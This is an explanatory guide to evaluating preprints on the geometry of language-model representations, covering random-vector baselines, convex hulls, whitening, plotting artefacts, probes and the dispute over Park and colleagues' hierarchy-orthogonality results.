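# How to judge speculative preprints about the geometry of AI representations

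## What does a representation-geometry preprint claim, and what is there to decide?

Representation geometry is the study of the distances, angles, directions and shapes in the numbers that a neural network computes. A language model turns every piece of text into long lists of numbers. Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point, so a collection of texts becomes a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. They often find patterns in that cloud, such as weekdays on a ring, place names laid out by latitude and longitude, or a line that runs from bad film reviews to good ones.

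Much of this work appears first as preprints, papers that researchers post online before any journal or conference has reviewed them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted the papers that use the name of the field's best-known idea, that networks represent concepts as directions, and found 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Some preprints also claim that the pattern they report matters for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) or bears on machine consciousness. For example, *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (Zhao, 2026) reports a "consciousness spectrum" in sentence embeddings. Readers have to decide how much time to give such a paper, and that depends on what exactly it claims.

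### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. Researchers call this vector an embedding, and they use the same word for a vector that represents a whole sentence or an image. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector by adding numbers computed from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" soon differs between "river bank" and "savings bank". An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that many of these papers use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

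At the end of the stack, the model scores every possible next token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)\cdot u(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(x)\cdot u(y')}}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the final activation for the text $x$, and $u(y)$ is a learned vector for the token $y$. For vectors of a given length, the product $h(x)\cdot u(y)$ is largest when the two point the same way, so directions in the last layer directly affect the output. Some well-known proofs that concepts should form straight directions start from this formula. Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs therefore apply only to the last layer, while many reported findings come from the middle of the network.

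A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation in text. A sentence-embedding model produces a single vector for a whole text, and people use it for search and for sorting documents. The two are often built from the same earlier model. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, converts a language model into a sentence-embedding model by averaging the final-layer vectors over all the tokens, scaling the average to length 1, and then training the entire model contrastively.

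Contrastive training means showing the model a text $x$, a matching text $y^+$ and some non-matching texts $y_i^-$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, give the standard loss, the number that training pushes down:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

The function $s$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With one matching text, one non-matching text and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 if both texts have similarity 0.5 to $x$. It drops to about 0.002 if the matching text scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.2.

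Training an embedding model directly adjusts the distances between texts, whereas in a chat model those distances are a by-product of learning to predict words. If an embedding model places sentences about serenity close together, it is doing more or less what its developers trained it to do. The cluster is also weak evidence about any chat model, even one built from the same base model, because contrastive training has changed the embedding model's weights. Some researchers instead take a sentence vector from a text-generating model. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses the activation at the last token for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. A reader should check early which model and layer the vectors came from, and how many token vectors were combined into one.

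### The usual tools

**Cosine similarity** measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths: $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.

A **direction** is a vector that stands for a concept, and researchers usually compute one by subtracting averages. *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on controlling the personality of language models, computes a direction $v$ by taking the mean activation over responses that show a trait and subtracting the mean over responses that suppress it. The product $h\cdot v$ then measures the trait in a new activation $h$. Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ pushes the model toward the trait, which researchers call steering. Measuring and steering are separate experiments. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does both on models that play games such as the Prisoner's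 Dilemma, and also records the models' choices.

A **probe** is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. For example, a probe might take the activation for "Lisbon" and return a latitude.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe, training minimises

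$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the last term counts how many directions are in use. The famous example is a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge.

**PCA** and **UMAP** produce the plots. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, and a plot shows two of them. The weekday ring in GPT-2 appears in the second and third directions, because the first captures only a kind of intensity. UMAP bends the space to keep near neighbours close together. In a UMAP plot of news stories, sport and politics may form separate clusters, but the distance between them means little.

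### Four kinds of claim

The most common claim is that a concept has a direction. Lee and colleagues list examples including gender, sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and political leaning. They argue that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. In one study "gender" meant turning "king" into "queen", and in another it meant bias in sentences about nurses. Changing the dataset alone can also change the result. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies solved by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% on a larger one.

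Other papers report a shape, such as a circle, a polytope (a flat-sided figure like a triangle or a pyramid) or a manifold (a smooth curve or surface). *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) starts from the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, and reports similar curves for bracket depth and table columns in three models. Polytopes have mostly been found in small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on artificial sequences. These models' activations form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with a corner for each hidden state of the process that generated the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) takes up the open question of whether models trained on ordinary text form similar shapes.

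A two-dimensional plot of a feature may show two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two statistically independent parts, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may well split this way, but a ring of weekdays doesn't, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

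That matters for claims to have found a map of the world, in which positions inside the network reproduce a layout outside it. Besides geography, the standard example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", linear probes on the same activations reached 99%.

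Finally, some papers claim that two models resemble each other. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares how similarly a language model represents different captions with how similarly an image model represents the matching pictures. The thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) goes further, reporting that independently trained models share enough structure for researchers to translate one model's vectors into another's.

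Theory is little help in judging these claims in advance. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that there is no accepted account of how language models organise meaning, so we can't dismiss an odd shape for contradicting established theory.

### Five levels of claim

Take an invented finding. A team runs calm and agitated messages through a chat model and subtracts the average layer-20 activation of the agitated ones from that of the calm ones. The team calls the result the calmness direction. A paper about it could make any of these claims:

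| Level of claim | The calmness finding at this level | New evidence the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information is decodable | A linear probe separates calm messages from agitated ones. | Accuracy well above chance on messages the probe has not seen |
| 2. It has a shape | Messages lie along one straight line, in order from panic to serenity. | Independent ratings of calm that match positions on the line, and a null model (the same analysis with the structure destroyed) that yields no such line |
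| 3. It comes from training | The model learned this line. | An untrained control (the same architecture with random weights) that lacks it, and a simple count of words like "panic" that fails to reproduce it |
| 4. The model uses it | The model relies on the direction when it writes a soothing reply. | A causal intervention: shifting activations along the direction changes replies as predicted, and an equal shift along a random direction does not |
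| 5. It matters for safety or minds | A monitor on the direction catches dangerous replies; or, the model feels calm. | For safety, better results than cheaper methods on a realistic task; for minds, an argument that links the mechanism to experience |

The rows are numbered partly for convenience. A team can show that a model uses a direction without knowing anything about the shape around it, but the claim in each row still needs its own evidence.

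A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use. Calm messages also tend to be polite, so a calmness probe will score well even if the model sets its tone by politeness alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the same problem with refusal. A probe shows that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, meaning that knowing the activation $h$ helps to predict whether the model refuses. To find out whether the activation affects refusal, we need $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the probability of refusal after someone sets the activation to a new value. Even a successful intervention shows only that changing this activation changes refusals on the prompts tested, not that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak.

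A model's representations can form a clear shape that the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues found rings of weekdays and months in GPT-2, then asked it questions like "Two days from Monday is". It got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, which is about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B, a larger model with the same kind of rings, got 31 and 125 right. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to another day's place on the ring and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a question about that other day. This shows that Mistral uses its ring, which a plot alone could not show, because a plot of GPT-2's ring would have looked just as good.

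A paper's wording often blurs these levels. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as more strongly causal than the method supports, or 47% under stricter coding. The wording responsible was typically a verb like "encodes" or a phrase like "the circuit". Language models did the coding and agreed with one another only moderately, and the researchers warn against taking the figure as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable. A reader can guard against the problem by finding the main verb in the abstract and checking which experiment supports it.

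### Who does this work, and why

The field is small. The 2025 edition of Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry*, part of an overview of AI safety research, puts this agenda at 10 to 50 full-time workers. It names the research group Simplex and the Insight + Interaction Lab, among others. Their hope is to find structure in activations without deciding beforehand what to look for, and then to use it, for instance to guide training. Simplex's funder expects tools that can monitor and steer AI systems, according to Astera's *AI Safety* page. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* (2026) has a more specific target, which is to detect when a model takes itself to be in a test. (Such hopes are also an incentive to mention safety.)

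The most ambitious example is *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks and says nobody can fully follow the computation without them. In its demonstration, a small model predicts pictures of a car in a valley, and the activations for the car's positions form a curve. Moving an activation along the curve rolls the car smoothly up and down the hill, while moving it in a straight line garbles the picture or makes the car jump. This is a toy example, and a car's position is a much simpler property than honesty.

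Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) present better evidence in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3% of their questions of the form "What month is four months after June?". They trained it to place the numbers in each question more exactly on ideal rings inside layer 18, without training it on the right answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied just the sharpened rings into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. The geometry was a good training target, but the sharper rings alone did not produce the improvement.

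According to FAR.AI's report *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Atticus Geiger of Goodfire argued at a July 2026 meeting that labelling a direction "deception" is no evidence that it does anything in the model.

### Five outcomes and two kinds of error

Triage means choosing quickly among five outcomes: setting the paper aside, noting it, reading it closely, replicating it or building on it. Setting it aside means doing nothing further with it. Noting it means taking a few minutes to write down the claim, its level and the missing evidence. Reading it closely means going through the methods and controls, which may take an afternoon. Replicating it means testing the same claim with new data, new models or an independent method; rerunning the same analysis on the same data and model is only a reproduction. Building on it means letting a later experiment, tool or argument depend on the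 claim being true.

The right decision depends on the level of claim the researcher needs. A decodable signal is enough for sorting customer emails by tone, but not for an alarm that detects dangerous behaviour.

Trusting a false result wastes the reader's time and that of everyone who builds on it. Suppose a replication takes 2 weeks and the project that would rest on the finding takes 26. If the finding is false with probability $q$, starting the project without replicating wastes $26q$ weeks on average, while replicating first always takes 2 weeks. These are equal at $q = 2/26$, or about 8%. So if the replication gives the right verdict, doing it first saves time on average unless the team is already more than 92% sure of the finding. In practice people often skip it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have commonly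 treated hypotheses as conclusions because proper validation takes time and labour. The error can also spread well beyond one project. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of the papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis assume it to justify their methods.

Ignoring a true and useful result is a harder mistake to notice, because nobody records the experiments they never thought to run. Todd and colleagues needed the papers about numbers on rings to know what to train toward, though those papers could easily have looked like curiosities. When a claim would matter if true but its evidence goes no further than a probe or a plot, noting it is a better default than setting it aside, because a note takes minutes and the loss from missing a true result is invisible.

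## Would random data show the same shape?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points form striking patterns. Almost any two are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, every point lies on the outside of the cloud, and common plotting methods can arrange the points in arcs or islands. One of these patterns in a preprint counts as a finding only if the same analysis gives a different result on random data.

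### Angles between random vectors

Take two vectors of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, each pointing in a random direction. Rotating both together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so we can turn the space until the first vector is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second vector, $v_1$. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/n$:

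$$E[\cos] = E[v_1] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{SD}[\cos] = \sqrt{E[v_1^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 3 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the angles vary widely. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, the standard deviation is 0.022, which puts about 95% of random pairs between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees. That two concepts are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) is therefore not a finding by itself.

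The same baseline shows when a small cosine is worth attention. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared an emotion vector, the average activation on texts about that emotion, with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the emotion's name. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the mean cosine was only 0.06, but unrelated directions typically have cosines of about 0.017. The small overlap also affected the model's output. Adding the emotion vector raised the name to about 50th place among all tokens, while adding random directions left it in the thousands or lower.

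A team that searches through many pairs needs a higher baseline than $1/\sqrt{n}$. A thousand vectors make 499,500 pairs, and at $n = 2048$ the largest cosine among that many random pairs is about 0.1.

The formula also assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly $\sqrt{\sum \lambda_i^2} / \sum \lambda_i$. If 10 of the 2,048 directions carry half the variance and the others share the rest evenly, the standard deviation is 0.16. A cosine of 0.3 is then less than 2 standard deviations from zero, compared with more than 13 using the simple formula. A safer baseline is a set of vectors from the same model, such as averages over randomly chosen texts.

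### Why every point is a corner

The convex hull of some points is the smallest region without dents that contains them. Three points give a triangle, and four points that don't share a plane give a triangular pyramid. Mathematicians call these shapes, and their higher-dimensional versions, simplices.

In a 2,048-dimensional space, a new random point falls outside the hull of 2,048 or fewer points with probability 1. The hull is flat in that space, like a triangle in a room, and a speck of dust floating in the room will practically never lie exactly in the triangle's plane. For the same reason, any four random vectors form a triangular pyramid, so "the four categories form a simplex" would be true of almost any four categories.

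Adding more points hardly helps. For a new point $x$ to lie inside the hull, in every direction at least one old point must extend as far as $x$ does. Suppose all the points come from a standard normal distribution, so that each coordinate has variance 1. Then $x$ has length about $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$, while the old points' positions along the direction of $x$ have a standard deviation of 1. One of them would have to land 45 standard deviations out, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{440}$ for each point.

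Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem about points spread evenly through an $n$-dimensional ball. If a sample has fewer than about $2^{n/2}/n$ points, a new point almost surely falls outside its convex hull. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, that threshold is roughly $10^{305}$ points. According to *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024), the threshold is generally smallest for distributions with heavy tails, but even then it grows exponentially with the dimension.

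Learned representations behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took image features from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and kept only a few randomly selected dimensions. They measured what share of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 dimensions, the share was 90% for the trained network and 91% for the same network with random weights. With 30 dimensions, the shares were 1% and 3%.

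A test point's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies inside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with versions whose pixels have been shuffled. In both cases the test pictures lie outside the hull of their training pictures, but the real test pictures are much closer to theirs.

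### What whitening does to angles

Whitening stretches and squeezes a cloud of points until it varies equally in every direction. If $\gamma$ is a vector, $\bar\gamma$ the average vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, the whitened vector is

$$g = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\gamma - \bar\gamma)$$

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud centred on zero has a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The vectors (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are almost opposite before whitening, with a cosine of −0.98, and are also at right angles afterwards.

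For a whole vocabulary there is an exact result. After whitening $k$ token vectors, the average of $g g^\top$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}(g_i \cdot g_j)^2 = n$$

The average squared length is also $n$. If the vectors have similar lengths, the typical size of a cosine across the vocabulary is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same as for random vectors. This holds for any large vocabulary, including a randomly generated one. Meaning can still affect *which* pairs stray from 90 degrees, but after whitening it barely affects how close to 90 degrees the pairs are overall.

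### Arcs and islands

PCA turns almost any smooth sequence into an arc. Consider a random walk in a space with very many dimensions, where every step goes in a new random direction. The steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. All long random walks therefore have nearly the same shape, and PCA draws the same picture of each. If $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the $k$-th PCA coordinate is proportional to $\cos(k\pi t)/k$. The first two are

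$$x = \cos(\pi t), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi t) = x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A long random walk in a high-dimensional space looks like a parabola when plotted along its first two principal components. Component $k$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, so the first two account for 61% and 15%. Someone could truthfully write in the caption that the plot captures 76% of the variance, even though the only structure in the data is that each point is near the previous one.

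A team that plots messages in order from panic to serenity may get this arc simply because neighbouring messages use similar words. Shuffling the order is a poor check because PCA ignores order, so the points keep their positions and only their colours change. A random walk with the same number of points and similar step lengths is a better baseline. Rings, like the weekday ring in GPT-2, are harder to get by accident, because Sunday has to end up close to Monday, whereas the two ends of a high-dimensional random walk are the points farthest apart.

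UMAP has a different weakness. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and then searches for a flat layout that keeps linked points together. The link from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$ has strength

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that the strengths add up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$. The nearest neighbour always gets strength 1, however far away it is.

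In 2,048 dimensions, points from a standard normal distribution lie about 64 apart, give or take 1. Among 1,000 such points, the fifteenth-nearest neighbour of a point is typically less than 2% farther away than the nearest one, yet UMAP gives it a link only about a tenth as strong, so a tiny difference in distance becomes a large difference in attraction. This can produce clumps in pure noise, and it can turn a slight but real gap into a wide empty band on the plot. UMAP also hides how spread out each group is. Anyone who relies on such clusters should check them in the original space and run UMAP with the same settings on random vectors with the same covariance.

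Flat plots can also make points look surrounded when they aren't. Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of an eight-dimensional cube with eight methods, including t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP. No corner of the cube lies inside the hull of the others, but in all eight plots at least one did.

### Animals, emotions and nonsense

These effects were central to a dispute over an award-winning paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2025). Park, Choe and colleagues studied how a model represents hierarchies, such as a dog being a mammal and a mammal being an animal. They took Gemma's unembeddings, the learned vectors $u(y)$ that score each possible next token, and whitened them. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories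 that each had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

For each category $w$ they estimated a vector $\ell_w$. They looked for a direction along which the category's words bunch together, away from the rest of the vocabulary, and scaled the vector so that words in the category should score 1 on it and other words 0:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\ell_w \cdot g(y)}{\|\ell_w\|^2}$$

Their theory starts from a requirement on what a good "animal" vector does. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. If vectors with this property exist, a parent category must be at right angles to the difference between child and parent:

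$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Across WordNet, these cosines were close to 0 in Gemma 2B, with similar results for Llama 3 8B. Park and colleagues also described a set of categories, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, as a polytope with one category at each corner. Their paper won the best-paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs). ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, then selected it for a talk, as it did for 1.8% of submissions.

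A skeptical blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the team's code on other word lists written by ChatGPT. One list sorted emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another had five categories of unrelated words, the first of which began "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". The plots showed the same right angles and simplices. One commenter wondered whether the original paper had used any shuffled controls, which are routine in other sciences, and it had not.

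Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random numbers and still found the pattern. In the abstract, they call the orthogonality and the polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

### Bleggs and rubes

The critics explained the problem with a made-up language. It has six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a six-dimensional space, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. (If whitening also subtracts the mean, as in Park's formula, every pair has a cosine of −1/5 instead of 0. The discrepancy shrinks as the vocabulary and the space grow.)

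Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are bleggs, and *d*, *e* and *f* are rubes. Among the bleggs, *a* is a lant, *b* is a nant and *c* is a blip. Let each category's vector be the average of its tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c), \quad \ell_{\text{rube}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(d+e+f), \quad \ell_{\text{lant}} = a, \quad \ell_{\text{nant}} = b$$

The relationships that Park's theory predicts then hold exactly:

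$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{nant}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

$$(\ell_{\text{blegg}} - \ell_{\text{rube}})\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{nant}}) = 0$$

(The critics used sums instead of averages. With sums, the first product is −2, so their version contains a slip. Averages meet Park's requirement that every blegg scores 1 on the blegg vector, and with them the example works.)

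Nothing about bleggs came from language or training. The products are zero because the tokens are perpendicular and every lant is also a blegg, so the lant's token is part of the blegg average. Gemma has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, far too many for all to be perpendicular. But random vectors in that space are nearly perpendicular, so an invented hierarchy over them would approximately pass the test.

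### Park's reply

In the comments under the first post, Kiho Park pointed out that the plot seeming to show joy at right angles to sadness only showed joy words in the plane of two other vectors, sadness and emotion in general. It didn't use a vector for joy. Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' own word lists and got a cosine of 0.22 between them. That is ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two aren't orthogonal.

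On this example, the critics were wrong about the measurement and probably also about what to expect. They had expected a negative cosine because joy and sadness are opposites. But the unembeddings reflect which words suit a context, and a sentence like "She was overcome with…" makes both words more likely. The team had made much the same point to the critics by email.

Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the team added two to the next version of the paper.

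One replaced each category's parent with a randomly selected category. The cosines were then far from 0, which the team took as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. But this comparison is much weaker than it looks. If a parent vector $p$ and a child vector $c$ are unrelated, $p \cdot c \approx 0$, and

$$\cos(p,\, c - p) \approx \frac{-\|p\|^2}{\|p\|\sqrt{\|p\|^2 + \|c\|^2}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

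when both have the same length. The number is far from 0 only because $p$ appears on both sides. The nonsense language passes this control too. With rubes as the false parent of lants, the cosine is −0.5, while with bleggs it is 0. Lee and colleagues make the same objection in their survey. The contrast, they note, largely comes down to the fact that a random vector has a length other than zero.

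The other baseline was a proper null model. The team shuffled the unembeddings, so that the word "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich" and "tiger" the vector for "France". Shuffling destroys meaning but keeps the lists intact, so every word listed under mammal is still listed under animal. The shuffled vectors were also orthogonal. The paper's appendix explains this with essentially the blegg argument, that averages of random vectors give a right angle whenever a child's words are a subset of its parent's.

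So the team reduced the overlap by estimating each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words. The sample for "animal" now lacked some of the words in the sample for "mammal". The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, but the cosines for the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2, which is nine standard deviations from 0 in Gemma's space.

### What the split shows

The fall to −0.2 is what arithmetic predicts for random vectors. Let a parent have $M$ words and let each word have a random vector with squared length $n$. The parent's vector $p$ is the average of $0.7M$ of them, so $\|p\|^2 = n/(0.7M)$. The child's vector $c$ has something in common with $p$ only through the words that landed in both samples, and this gives $p \cdot c = n/M$. Therefore

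$$p\cdot(c - p) = \frac{n}{M} - \frac{n}{0.7M} = -0.43\,\frac{n}{M}$$

For a child with half as many words as its parent, the cosine comes out at −0.24.

The real vectors don't behave like this, because animal words left out of the sample still resemble the ones in it. Orthogonality here means $p \cdot c = \|p\|^2$, so the child's vector scores 1 on its parent's vector, using the scores above. This means mammals are about as "animal" as animals in general. Random vectors can meet that condition only if the parent and child share words. Gemma's vectors meet it without sharing all of them, which is a property of the model that shuffling destroys.

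In the data, words in a category have a common component, and subcategories have about as much of it as the category as a whole. This is a more modest finding than the paper's phrase "hierarchy is encoded as orthogonality", which suggests a special arrangement for storing hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports approximate orthogonality even in embeddings built only from counts of which words appear together.

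The shuffled comparisons in the final paper look like this:

| Measurement in Gemma 2B | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of words that the estimate didn't use on their own category's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | Positive, in line with WordNet | Near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child-minus-parent, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
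| The same cosine, using separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The top row shows the strongest result. Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This supports the claim that the unembeddings contain a direction for most WordNet categories. Random data also doesn't reproduce the similarity between siblings.

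Orthogonality on the full word lists doesn't count as evidence, and on the split lists only the modest result above holds. That result also depends on whitening. When the team only centred the vectors, the cosines were no longer close to 0. Whitening is legitimate because applying the inverse transformation to the final activations leaves every output probability unchanged, but the right angle is then a property of the model and the chosen coordinates together.

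The polytopes do worst on this test because the paper defines the representation of a set of categories as the convex hull of their vectors, so any vectors would produce a polytope. Behind the definition is a testable prediction that each category's words should gather at its own corner. Park acknowledged in the reply that the words are slightly dispersed in practice, and the final paper doesn't compare its polytopes with shuffled ones. One reader of the first post drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of the polytope might therefore distinguish real categories from random ones, but one informal rerun isn't enough to establish that.

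It is fair to call the polytopes and the original orthogonality test "trivially true", but not the scores of new words or the later split test. At ICLR 2025, Choe and colleagues still presented all three claims in their talk, including the polytopes, and Golechha and colleagues still said in their poster that random concepts follow exactly the same geometry. A reader who relied on the prize and the talk would have overestimated what the results showed, and one who relied on the poster would have underestimated it.

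The surviving result may also be narrow. Gangloff applied Park's estimation method to mathematical structures such as groups and rings, using activations on texts about each structure instead of unembeddings, and found that the orthogonality didn't hold. The concepts, models and vectors all differ, so this doesn't refute the result for Gemma's vocabulary, but it is a reason not to assume that the right angles appear in every hierarchy.

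### A shuffled-parent test in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four models, and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They used a linear map to approximate the step from the activation for "Tokyo" to the later activation for "Japan" in a prompt like "Tokyo is part of". Running that map backwards gave them a direction for each parent concept. They fitted the maps on some branches of a hierarchy, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

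The method picked the correct parent in 74% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. The team then shuffled the parents among items of the same kind and level, so that Tokyo's listed parent might become Egypt. Accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%. This rules out one trivial explanation, that the method only distinguishes countries from cities.

The drop is less impressive than it sounds, because Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on correct pairs and shuffled only the answers they used for marking. Any method that gets 80% of answers right will score close to zero when someone scrambles the answer key. The test shows that the method predicts individual parents, but not what it would find in data without a hierarchy. Park's shuffle was stricter in this respect because the team re-estimated every vector from the shuffled data.

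A second control used random directions. The researchers edited the activation for a name to move it from one parent to another, for instance from France to Germany for "Paris", and counted how often the model then rated the new parent above the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B this worked 56% of the time with their directions and 0.14% of the time with random directions of the same length, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the result.

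These experiments are good evidence that parent–child relations can be decoded from the middle layers, and that the directions can affect answers in at least some models. They don't test Park's right angles, because the team thought that method didn't apply to the middle layers.

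## Would an untrained network or a simple word count do as well?

These preprints most often report that a probe can decode some property from a model's activations. Suppose a linear probe on layer 20 tells calm messages from agitated ones with 85% accuracy. That figure means little until we know how a word count and an untrained network score on the same messages. If a simple count of words like "panic" also gets 85%, the result may reflect little more than how people write when they are upset. If the same kind of probe gets 85% on a network with random weights, training did not produce the result.

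### A probe can fit almost any labels

Take $N$ messages and write their activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column for each of the $d$ dimensions. Give every message a label of +1 or −1 and collect the labels in a vector $y$. If there are no more messages than dimensions, and no row is a combination of the others, then

$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y \quad \text{gives} \quad Xw = y$$

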